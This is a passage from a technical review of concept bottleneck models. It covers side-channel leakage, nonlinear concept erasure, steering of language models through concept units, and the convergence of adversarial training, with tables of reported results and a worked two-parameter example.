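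A successful probe is not conclusive either. In the earlier example where breast and underparts colour agree in 90% of birds, a side channel that carries only underparts colour would let a probe predict breast colour with 90% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg reduced this problem by balancing each attribute against the task label. When they deliberately correlated race with sentiment in the training data, they still used balanced data for the probe, so it couldn't succeed just by predicting sentiment. The probe reached 73.5% accuracy without an adversary, 60.6% with one, 70.8% with two and 58.6% with five.

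### Nonlinear erasure since 2025

Newer methods try to remove nonlinear information from frozen representations. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes the distribution of representations similar for every value of the concept while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. Probe accuracy fell to near chance in some settings, and the concept became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions. The standard form of the method had trouble removing strong linear signals.

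Another method, Obliviator, expands the representation into many random nonlinear features and repeatedly deletes the directions that best predict the concept. The expansion can expose dependencies that a linear method misses, such as the sign product. *MANCE* (2026) notes the practical drawback that Obliviator's output may not have the same number of dimensions as the original representation. MANCE is an addition to existing erasers that keeps edited representations close to ones the model naturally produces.

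*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, reports some of the strongest results so far. Its encoder minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent, given a suitable choice of kernel and unlimited data. The tests used biographies again, with new classifiers trained after erasure to predict gender and profession:

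| Source of representations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Profession accuracy, Obliviator at similar gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The paper treats 56% as roughly chance for this dataset, so gender was still partly recoverable from the Llama representations at the setting shown. The paper also proves that erasure is complete if the erased representation is independent of the concept and a decoder can perfectly rebuild the original representation from the erased one and the concept. But training isn't guaranteed to meet either condition. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping, which isn't true of gender and profession. When a concept is related to the information worth keeping, no method can completely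 erase the concept and fully preserve that information. In a simulation, weak dependence caused only a small loss of performance.

These results show that nonlinear erasure can bring concept prediction close to chance without destroying task performance, at least on frozen representations. Concept bottleneck models are a harder case because their encoder and label predictor keep adapting during adversarial training. The direct test would be to freeze such a model, train several nonlinear probes on its side channel and evaluate them on new, balanced data. Chance accuracy would apply only to those probes, but it would be much better evidence of erasure than the training adversary's score.

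## Does removing leakage make a model easier to steer?

An adversary that leaves some concept information behind could still be useful if it makes the model rely on its concept units. Sun and colleagues tested this by training their language model with and without the adversary and comparing how well each version followed its concept settings. Their results are the most direct evidence that removing leakage improves steering. Later experiments found other obstacles to steering, and also found one model that people could steer despite remaining leakage.

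### The Concept Bottleneck LLM with and without its adversary

Sun and colleagues used four datasets. SST2 (sentences from film reviews) and Yelp (reviews of businesses) have two concepts each, positive and negative. AGNews has four news topics, and DBpedia has 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry, such as company or village. They generated texts without a prompt, setting each concept's unit to 100 in turn and the others to 0. They then classified the texts with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller language model.

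| Dataset | Chance | Steerability without adversary | Steerability with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| AGNews | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| DBpedia | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

If each concept is the target for the same number of texts, a model that ignores its concept units scores at chance, no matter how skewed its output is. For example, when half the targets are positive and half are negative, a model that writes only positive reviews matches the target half the time and scores 0.5.

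Sun and colleagues describe the scores without the adversary as close to random generation. This fits SST2, where the score was only 14% of the way from chance to perfect. On DBpedia it was 15% of the way, although the score of 0.21 is three times chance. On Yelp and AGNews it was 38% and 36% of the way, so the concept units clearly had some effect. With the adversary, the scores were 64% to 90% of the way from chance to perfect.

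The gains are too large to be sampling noise. Even if each score came from only 100 texts, its standard error would be at most 5 points, and the smallest gain is 25 points. Differences between training runs could add uncertainty, and the paper gives only one score per setting.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the text stayed fluent by measuring its perplexity, which shows how badly another language model, here the original Llama 3, predicts it. A perplexity of 20 means that the average token was as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones.

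| Dataset | Without adversary | With adversary | Fine-tuned Llama 3, no concept layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 59.19 | 116.22 | 84.70 |
| Yelp | 12.39 | 13.03 | 6.62 |
| AGNews | 17.93 | 18.25 | 12.52 |
| DBpedia | 35.13 | 37.59 | 41.50 |

They argue that small differences don't matter, because the perplexity of disfluent text can quickly reach about 500. This is reasonable for the last three datasets, where the adversary raised perplexity by 2% to 7%. On Yelp, the concept layer affected perplexity much more than the adversary did. But on SST2, the adversary nearly doubled perplexity, making each token about 1 bit harder to predict. The description of this test mentions no intervention, so the figures may not apply to steered text.

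### Why the concept units had so little effect

The score of each possible next token in this model is a weighted sum:

score = w·c + v·z + b

Here w and v are the weights of the concept units c and the side channel z. A side channel that copies a concept can take over part of the weight of that concept's unit, as in the earlier example with nine copies.

Setting a unit to 100 should make up for a weight that is merely small. Suppose the sport unit has a value of 5 in ordinary sports articles, and copies have reduced its weight for the word "goal" from W to W/10. Raising the unit from 0 to 100 then adds 100 × W/10 = 10W to the word's score, twice the 5W that an ordinary sports article would add in a model without copies.

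The weak steering without the adversary therefore suggests that many of these weights were close to zero. A possible reason is that the training penalty applies only to the concept units' weights and includes the sum of their absolute values, which can push a weight to exactly zero. If this is the cause, dropping the penalty or applying it to both sets of weights might restore some steering without an adversary. Sun and colleagues do not report trying either change.

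Starting without a prompt also makes the test easier for a model with leakage. The side channel has no topic to copy at the first token, and once the model has written a few sports words, copying them reinforces the sport setting. If the user's prompt were about business, copying would work against that setting from the start. The chatbot version is closer to this harder test because it answers a user's request. It scored 0.91 with the adversary, but Sun and colleagues give no score for a chatbot without one.

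### What the comparison leaves open

Each text has exactly one concept, its dataset label, so steering means choosing one of at most 14 categories. Concepts such as sarcasm or a formal tone can occur together and with any topic, and these results don't show whether an adversary would separate them equally well.

Sun and colleagues also didn't compare the adversary with other ways of separating the side channel. A covariance penalty, which detects the same copies as their linear adversary, might produce much of the same gain.

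Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, reran the released Yelp model and reproduced its steerability score of 0.95. Nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of the comparison without the adversary, and Sun and colleagues' tests on other base models don't include that comparison either. In those tests, Llama 2 with the adversary scored between 0.86 and 0.93. Mistral with the adversary scored 0.82 to 0.85 on three datasets but only 0.62 on AGNews, not far above the 0.52 that Llama 3 reached without an adversary.

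Bing and Shao also found a reason not to rely on a single judge. In one of their Yelp tests, their own model produced broken text with a perplexity of 432. Sun and colleagues' judge scored this text 0.916, while a second classifier scored it 0.5. Bing and Shao attribute the high score to the judge labelling broken text as positive by default. This can't be the whole explanation, because a judge that labelled every text positive would also give a score of 0.5, and this one labelled 83% of the texts with a negative target as negative. The broken text must still have contained cues to its target, so a high steerability score doesn't show that the text is readable.

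### Settings far from the training values

Bing and Shao studied a different obstacle to steering. Their model writes restaurant reviews with a chosen sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. During training, a concept encoder turns a real review into a code of 128 numbers, 32 for each attribute, and a classifier predicts each attribute from its 32 numbers. The code then adjusts every layer of a language model that learns to reproduce the review. When the model writes a new review, there is no text to encode, so the code must come from another source.

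One method is to search for a code that makes the classifiers predict the desired attributes. But the classifiers' loss has no minimum at any finite code. For a yes-or-no attribute, a score of 5 gives a probability of 99.3% and a score of 10 gives 99.995%, so the search can always reduce the loss by moving further out. After 50 steps, the classifiers predicted the desired attributes from the codes, but the reviews matched those attributes no more often than chance.

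Bing and Shao compared this search with several alternatives on the same trained models. The table gives the average accuracy over the four attributes. Chance accuracy is 42.5%, because three attributes have two values and cuisine has five.

| Source of the code | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Search against the classifiers | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Search with a penalty for distance from the average training code | 57.5% | 52.9% |
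| Random sample from a learned distribution of codes for the desired attributes | 57.2% | 70.0% |
| Predicted average code for the desired attributes | 67.7% | 81.7% |

The codes from the plain search lay 3 to 7 times as far from the training codes as codes that worked. In the Llama model, these codes changed the last layer's activations by 85 times their own size. A penalty that applied only beyond two standard deviations from the average still raised accuracy by about 9 points. This is good evidence that distance from the training codes caused much of the failure.

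The best method was what Bing and Shao call a prior, a small network that they fitted after training to predict the encoder's average code for each combination of attributes. It takes under a minute to fit and doesn't change the model.

Averaged codes scored 10 to 12 points higher than random samples, which suggests that leakage mattered too. In a medium-sized GPT-2 model, codes for reviews with the same four attributes had a standard deviation of 0.43 per number, compared with only 0.33 for the averages of different combinations. Much of what a code contained was therefore specific to one review, which makes it leakage inside the concept values. Averaging removes this variation, which random samples keep, so it appears to have reduced the harm from leakage without an adversary.

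On Yelp, the prior scored 0.964 with the same Llama 3 base model and judge that Sun and colleagues used, slightly above the 0.950 of their model trained with an adversary. Bing and Shao's model lacks the kind of side channel that Sun and colleagues' adversary acts on, so this result shows only that a model with a different design can be steered equally well.

Sun and colleagues' setting of 100 worked, though it may also lie far from the training values. Their concept units feed only the final linear layer, so a large value raises or lowers token scores without disrupting any later layers. Changes earlier in a network carry more risk. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports that adding a fixed vector to a language model's internal state often produced repetitive, incoherent text, and suggests that this pushed the state outside its normal range. Madsen and colleagues gave a similar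 explanation for the Steerling-8B concepts that never responded to steering.

Steering can also fail because the method damages the model's internal state even before it changes a concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports an attempt to make a language model less toxic by rebuilding its internal state from a version with the concept erased and a new value for that concept. When the erased version had 512 numbers, perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Perplexity also rose this way when the method rebuilt the state without changing the concept, so the rebuilding caused the damage. With 2,048 numbers, and training on only the last four positions of the prompt, the model produced usable text with a perplexity of 10.9. Its toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.050, while rebuilding alone reduced it only to 0.145.

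A unit that clearly represents its concept may still be poor at steering the model. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds named concept units to a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another model's internal state using many units, only a few of which are active at once. The concept units were easier to interpret than the autoencoder units that the method kept, but they steered less well. A loss that directly rewards steering improved steerability by 2.9%.

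### Steering while copies remain

Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, steered Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, without an adversary or any penalty on copies. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions in its internal state as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming.

Training had two stages. The first wrote the correct flag values into every layer, so the model could learn to use the flags before it could produce them. The second stopped supplying the values and added a loss that rewarded the model for producing them itself. The other 3,056 dimensions were unrestricted, so the model could have kept its own copies of the concepts there and ignored the flags.

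Ye and Cui steered the model by overwriting the flags at every layer. When they asked for a funny story and turned on the flags for animals and dogs, the model wrote about a mischievous dog. With animals on and dogs off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With the flags for animals, dogs and programming all on, it wrote about a dog learning to code.

They then trained linear probes to see how much concept information remained outside the flags:

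| Concept | Original model, all dimensions | Trained model, without the 16 flag dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Ye and Cui's explanation for the drops is that once the flags reliably supply a concept, a second copy takes up dimensions the model could use for something else, so training gradually removes it. The small drop for finance supports this, because finance had no flag. But the removal was far from complete, since a probe could still detect programming from the other dimensions with 93.2% accuracy. Even so, forcing the programming flag changed the story.

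One possible reason is that the interventions happen at different points in the model. Sun and colleagues change a unit just before the output, so the copies beside it stay the same for that token. Ye and Cui change the flags in every layer, and each later layer uses the new flags to compute the rest of its state, so the copies can change too. Probing the other dimensions during steering would test this, but Ye and Cui ran their probes without steering.

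The first training stage may also have helped. It set the flags by hand, as steering does, so the model had already learned to respond to values from outside. Guide Labs' steering phases for Steerling-8B had a similar purpose. Without a comparison model that skips the first stage, it is hard to tell how much of the control came from that stage and how much from removing the copies.

The evidence for control is also weaker than for the Concept Bottleneck LLM, because it consists of example texts instead of a score over many samples. The method may not extend to long concept lists. Reserving 16 dimensions raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 11.04 to 11.16, but reserving 128 raised it to 12.22. A model this size could not reserve a separate dimension for each of the more than 33,000 concepts in Steerling-8B's list.

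### Removing a concept without damaging others

Side-channel leakage puts information about a concept outside that concept's unit. The reverse problem, where the concept's unit also carries other information, makes steering less selective. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, studied this problem in a small network that compresses colours into four or five numbers and then reconstructs them. They assigned the first number to red by pulling about 83 labelled examples, out of 96,064 in total, towards it during training.

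They removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the red part of the code while the network runs, and the user can switch it off. Ablation permanently sets the weights that write and read the first number to zero. The table gives the increase in mean squared reconstruction error on colour values between 0 and 1:

| Training | Intervention | Red | Cyan | Lime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
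| Anchor only | Ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and isolation | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and isolation | Ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the anchor alone, ablation destroyed cyan as well as red. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had apparently placed it at the negative end of the same dimension. Suppression left cyan intact, so it must have acted only on codes that pointed towards red, although the paper's formula would remove both ends of the dimension.

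Fraser and Wielopolski fixed the problem by reserving the dimension for red. Early in training, extra penalties pushed every colour away from it, and later the anchor pulled red back. Ablation then removed red and left cyan intact. The error for red was 0.34, close to the 1/3 they calculated for a network that outputs random colours in place of red.

An adversary on the side channel doesn't provide this kind of isolation. It discourages copies of "sport" outside the sport unit but allows the sport unit to carry information about gender. Steering towards sport could then work well and still change the gender of the people in the text.

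The colour network also has a built-in protection against copies. It scales every code to a length of 1, so when the first number is 1, as it is for pure red, the others must be 0 and can't hold a second copy. A language model has no such protection, because it must represent a topic, a tone and a grammatical position at the same time.

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the experiments, argues that anchoring doesn't reward a network for hiding a concept, because it only influences where the network represents the concept. This could be an advantage over adversarial training, which rewards any encoding the adversary can't detect. But the results come from a toy network, and the table shows the most selective of the best models from 60 training runs. According to the summary, a transformer might bypass an anchored concept through its residual connections, or through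 attention to earlier words that mention the concept.

### When removing leakage is necessary

In the weighted sum for a token's score, an intervention changes the score by

Δscore = w·Δc + v·Δz

In Sun and colleagues' model, Δz is zero for the next token, so steering depends entirely on w. If copies carry so much of the weight that w is close to zero, no reasonable setting will steer the model unless those copies are removed or prevented from forming. If the network recomputes the side channel after the intervention, as Ye and Cui's model does with its later layers, v·Δz can move the score in the same direction, and copies may do no harm. Training that supplies concept values from outside can also keep w large while copies remain.

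Removing side-channel leakage is not enough to make a model easier to steer if the concept unit is set to a value outside the range that later layers have learned to handle, or if the unit also carries other concepts. Verghese and colleagues showed that setting only some of the concepts can make the output worse, even when the leakage meets the proposed conditions for being benign.

When steering fails, a designer can often find the cause by checking the weights first. If w is close to zero for words that clearly belong to the concept, the model is probably getting the concept from elsewhere, and an adversary or another separation method may help. If the weights are large but the text is incoherent, the designer should compare the setting with the unit's training values. If the text is fluent and on topic but also changes in other ways, the unit probably needs isolating.

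## Does adversarial training reach a stable equilibrium?

An adversary helps a designer only if training with it converges. In ordinary training, a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss, so the loss is a simple measure of progress. Adversarial training has no such measure, because changes to the network's side channel alter the adversary's loss, and improvements in the adversary alter the network's loss. Each can keep taking steps that lower its own loss without the pair getting any closer to a final state.

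Adversarial training is meant to reach an equilibrium, in which neither the network nor the adversary gains by changing alone. Ganin and Lempitsky wrote that gradient reversal converges to such a state but gave no proof. A model with only two parameters shows that gradient reversal may not converge.

### A game with two numbers

Let s be +1 for black wings and −1 for red ones, with both equally common. The side channel has one unit, z = a·s, and the network can change only a. The adversary multiplies z by a weight b to get its score for black wings. It gives the true colour a probability of σ(ab), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, so its loss is

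log(1 + exp(−ab))

This is an illustration, and it leaves out the label predictor and the task loss. Under gradient reversal, the adversary lowers this loss while the network raises it. If both take a step of size η at the same time, the updates are

a ← a − η b σ(−ab)

b ← b + η a σ(−ab)

When you square the two new values and add them, the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies a² + b² by 1 + η²σ(−ab)², which is always greater than 1. The only equilibrium is a = b = 0, and every step moves the pair further away from it. With η = 0.2 and a start at a = 1 and b = 0, the numbers develop like this:

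| Step | a | b | Adversary's probability for the true colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 63% |
| 19 | 0.01 | 1.07 | 50% |
| 26 | −0.80 | 0.78 | 35% |
| 33 | −1.17 | −0.07 | 52% |

The adversary first learns a positive weight, and the network responds by shrinking a. After 19 steps a is almost zero, but b is still large and pushes a past zero. The side channel now encodes the wing colours in reverse, and the adversary misclassifies every bird until its weight changes sign too. Near zero, one loop takes about 63 steps, and the distance from the equilibrium doubles in about 139 steps.

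With a smaller step of η = 0.01, the distance from equilibrium takes about 55,000 steps to double, so the pair circles at a nearly constant distance. How strongly the side channel encodes the concept then depends on when training stops. In a training log, the adversary's accuracy would swing above and below chance, but its average could still be close to 50%.

Adding a task loss can remove the equilibrium. Suppose the label predictor uses the side channel, so that raising a lowers the task loss at a constant rate k. The only stationary point is then a = 0 and b = 2k, where the task and adversarial gradients with respect to a cancel. But with b fixed at 2k, the network's combined payoff is log(2 cosh(ka)), which is lowest at a = 0, so changing a in either direction raises it.

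The uniform target, which rewards the network for making the adversary uncertain, changes the network's update to

a ← a − η a b² σ(ab) σ(−ab)

The change in a is now proportional to a, so with small steps a shrinks towards zero and never passes it. From a = 1 and b = 0, a tends to 0 while b settles near 1.7. The adversary's weight can stay there because its prediction is 50% whenever a is 0, so training no longer changes the network.

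Roy and Boddeti reported the same contrast in a game with three weights, one each for the encoder, the label predictor and the adversary. With the label predictor's weight fixed at zero, the other two weights circled under the reversed loss and converged under the uniform target. All four training examples had the same input, so this game tests whether the weights settle, but not whether the encoder removes any information. In a separate test on points drawn from four clusters, a new classifier predicted the sensitive attribute with 70% accuracy after training with the reversed loss and 63% after training with the uniform target.

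Convergence doesn't guarantee erasure, even in the two-number game. Unless a is exactly zero, the sign of z reveals the wing colour, so the side channel still carries 1 bit. If a is 0.001 and b is 1.7, the adversary gives the true colour a probability of 50.04%. A fresh probe could multiply z by 10,000 and be right every time. The adversary is slow to increase b because its gradient is proportional to a.

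### Damping the cycle

Weight decay on the adversary can make the reversal game converge. It subtracts ηγb from b at every step, where γ is the strength of the decay. Near zero, each step then multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − ηγ + η²/4 on average, so the pair spirals inward if γ is greater than η/4. With η = 0.2, γ must be greater than 0.05, so 0.01 is too weak, while 0.5 halves the distance in about 15 steps.

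*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) analyses the same equations for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained to make images and an adversary is trained to tell them from real ones. In the paper's simplest case, the real data are all at zero, the generator puts all its output at a single number, and the adversary has a single weight. The generator's number and the adversary's weight behave exactly like a and b.

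In one proof, the generator and the adversary keep circling the equilibrium even with infinitely small steps, and updating both at once moves them farther from it at any learning rate. When the two took turns, they stayed on a closed loop.

Methods that do converge include adding noise to the adversary's input and penalising the slope of its output. In the two-number game, the adversary's output is b·z, so its slope is b and the penalty is the same as weight decay. A popular method called WGAN-GP pushes the slope towards 1 instead of 0, so the adversary keeps pushing the generator even after the generator has matched the data. WGAN-GP doesn't converge in this game, although people have used it successfully in practice.

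Noise works because a large b also amplifies the noise, which makes the adversary's predictions worse. The table compares these changes near the equilibrium, with η = 0.2:

| Version of the reversal game | What happens |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | Distance doubles in about 139 steps |
| Taking turns | Circles, with one loop every 63 rounds |
| Taking turns, five adversary steps per round | Circles, with one loop every 28 rounds |
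| Simultaneous steps, weight decay of 0.5 on b | Distance halves in about 15 steps |
| Simultaneous steps, noise with standard deviation 1 | Distance halves in about 34 steps |

With noise, a small value of a also nearly erases the information about wing colour from the side channel. At this noise level and a = 0.1, only about 0.007 bits remain. However, the label predictor must also receive the noisy values, because otherwise it can still use the clean ones.

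For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues proved that the slope penalties lead to convergence, but only for training that starts close enough to an equilibrium and uses a small enough learning rate. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trained a GAN on images of 1,000 equally common kinds. A slope penalty on real images alone is enough for convergence near an equilibrium, but here it failed early in training, and varying its strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't help.

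Training became stable when Huang and colleagues penalised the adversary's slope on both real and generated images. They suggest that a powerful adversary's gradients can stay stable on real images but explode on generated ones. For a concept adversary, the natural equivalent would be to penalise the slope both where the concept is present and where it is absent, since the network can change its representations of both groups. Even with both penalties, the standard GAN loss produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds of image, while a modified loss produced them all.

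### Learning rates and better solvers

In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) analysed gradient reversal as a game between the label predictor, the feature extractor and the adversary. This game may have no equilibrium, so they assumed that one exists and that training starts near it.

Close to an equilibrium, a matrix describes how the current parameters determine the next step. Each of its eigenvalues has the form α + iβ. A negative α means a pull towards the equilibrium, and β is the speed of rotation around it. In ordinary training this matrix is symmetric, which makes every β zero. Gradient reversal breaks the symmetry. When rotation is stronger than the pull, the learning rate must satisfy

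η < −2α / (β² − α²)

In one of the paper's examples, α is −3 and β is about 99, which gives a limit on the learning rate of about 0.0006. The paper prints 0.0062, ten times what its formula gives. In the two-number game α is zero, so no learning rate is small enough.

Acuna and colleagues replace ordinary gradient descent with a more accurate numerical method called a Runge–Kutta solver. The simplest version takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then moves from the original point using the average of the old and new gradients. They proved that such solvers don't need the same limit on the learning rate as gradient descent.

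They tested the method on VisDA, a benchmark in which a network learns from computer renderings and then recognises objects in real photographs. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.8% with Ganin and Lempitsky's method, and from 72.9% to 76.4% with a newer adversarial method. The newer method reached peak accuracy in 10,500 iterations instead of 29,500. Each iteration took less than twice as long, so total training time fell. They also changed the batch size in the first comparison, which may have contributed to the gain.

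On a smaller task with handwritten digits, the solvers outperformed two other methods designed for games. One of these, extra-gradient, couldn't train at learning rates above 0.006 and did worse than ordinary gradient descent. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, was the least stable of the standard choices and diverged at rates above 0.001. This could matter for concept bottlenecks in language models, which developers usually train with Adam or a variant of it.

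These results measure how well a classifier transfers to new images, so they don't show that a better solver removes more information. A solver also can't make training converge if the true path doesn't lead to the equilibrium. In the two-number game with η = 0.2, the simplest Runge–Kutta solver lengthens the doubling time from 139 steps to about 55,000 because it follows the true path more closely. That path is a circle, so the pair still doesn't converge.

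Reaching an equilibrium may not be enough either. Acuna and colleagues give an example in which the label predictor and the feature extractor share the loss

½(x² + 4xy + y² − w²)

where x and y are their parameters and w is the adversary's. At x = y = w = 0, none of the three can gain by moving alone. But if the label predictor moved to x = −1 and the feature extractor to y = 1 together, their loss would fall from 0 to −1. Training can therefore settle in a state that is worse than one the two parts could reach by changing together.

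### Gradients of the wrong size

Gradient reversal gives the network its weakest signal on the examples where leakage is clearest. If the adversary gives the true concept value a probability q, the gradient of its loss with respect to its score has size 1 − q. The table compares this with the gradients from the uniform target and from training the network on swapped labels:

| Adversary's probability for the true value | Reversal | Uniform target | Swapped labels |
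|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The gradient is small on an example the adversary already classifies with confidence. That works for training the adversary, which has little more to learn from the example, but this is where the network's encoding most needs to change. The uniform target has the same weakness in a milder form. Swapped labels avoid it, but they still push the network when the adversary's prediction is 50/50, and Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement from them. The adversary's weights also multiply the gradient before it reaches the side channel, so large weights can partly make up for the small gradient.

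Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, suggest that this mismatch is one reason alternating phases, with the classifier retrained each time, worked better for them than a reversal layer. But *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) reports that a reversal layer did about as well as a three-step alternating procedure at labelling regions of images, was faster, and had one fewer setting to choose.

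### Schedules and other remedies

Ganin and Lempitsky used the same untuned schedule for λ, the weight on the reversed gradient, in every experiment. They also lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to about 0.0017 during training, using a formula they had tuned for convergence and low error on the labelled images.

In the two-number game, a small λ slows the circling and the outward drift but doesn't stop either. The schedule only postpones the problem, because λ reaches 0.99 halfway through training. The falling learning rate then slows the motion and can leave the two numbers at any point on their loop. A training curve could therefore look stable only because the steps had become small.

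*Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) still uses the schedule to train a model that detects lying from video and sound. *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared the schedule with several others, including a constant λ of 0.5, and chose λ = p², where p is the fraction of training completed. With p², λ reaches only 0.25 halfway through training, which gives the network longer to learn its main task first.

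In the two-number game, training the adversary for longer between network steps only makes *a* and *b* circle faster. In theory it should help, because the link between the adversary's loss and mutual information assumes the best possible adversary. But as long as *a* is positive, a larger *b* always lowers the adversary's loss, so the adversary has no best weight to reach. Weight decay gives it one. With γ = 0.5, if the adversary reaches its best weight before every network step, *a* shrinks by about 10% each time, without circling.

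*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), which describes an image generation method, uses several adversary updates per generator update for this reason. On one model, adversarial training took 4.8 times as long per epoch as the ordinary version, partly because of the extra network. Replacing a normalisation layer in the adversary with a simpler one removed large spikes in its gradients.

**Late introduction.** A designer can train the model first and add the adversary in a second stage. *Tackling Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* did this with its critic on the concept values and calls the result stable, but gives no figures. By the second stage, the network may already encode the concept strongly, and the gradient it receives through gradient reversal is then almost zero. For example, if a and b are both 3, a step with η = 0.2 changes a by less than 0.0001. Late introduction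 may therefore work better with a target whose gradient stays large, at least at first.

Restarting the adversary, which means replacing it with an untrained one, sets *b* to 0 in the two-number game. This removes *b*'s share of the distance from the equilibrium, so it can damp the cycle, depending on the timing. When *a* and *b* are near zero and η = 0.2, restarting every 10 steps cuts *a* to 57% of its previous size each time. Restarting every 31 steps, about half a loop, reverses the encoding and increases the size of *a* by 17%. In a bigger network, a new adversary might also find an encoding that the old one missed. Nobody appears to have published a test of restarts alone in a concept bottleneck model.

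Adding adversaries of the same form as the one in the two-number game doesn't damp the cycle if the network responds to their average, because that average follows the same equations as a single b. Adversaries with different architectures could still help by detecting different encodings. In Elazar and Goldberg's tests on tweets, extra adversaries helped only sometimes.

### Results across training runs

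Repeating training with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the examples, is the direct way to test stability. No concept bottleneck study appears to have done this for adversarial training and reported the spread. Sun and colleagues give one steerability score per dataset in their main comparison. Roy and Boddeti repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments five times but kept only the runs with the best trade-offs between task accuracy and leakage, so their results leave out the bad runs.

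Some research on leakage without adversaries does report how results vary between seeds. Park gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds for the shuffled-label test. In the related field of image generation, *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) examines how information about an image's class leaks into the part of a model meant to hold the image's style. Only one method in its main comparison has results from several seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. The paper acknowledges this imbalance and doesn't test the single-seed results for significance.

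In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the adversary clearly improved steering on all four datasets. This is indirect evidence that their training usually reaches a useful state, since a cycle that often ended with strong leakage would probably have spoiled at least one of these results. Their method also uses the uniform target, which converges in the two-number game. However, they train all the losses at the same time, and the token loss can keep rewarding the network for putting topic information back into the side channel.

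Repeating the comparison with and without the adversary over five or more seeds would show how reliable the gain is. Testing several late checkpoints from each run would show whether the model has settled or training happened to stop at a good moment. For each checkpoint, researchers could record the adversary's accuracy, the size of the side channel's values, the accuracy of a newly trained probe and the steerability score. If the network and adversary are cycling, the adversary's accuracy should fluctuate around chance across checkpoints. If the network is only shrinking the side channel's values, the adversary should stay at chance while a probe that rescales them still recovers the concept.
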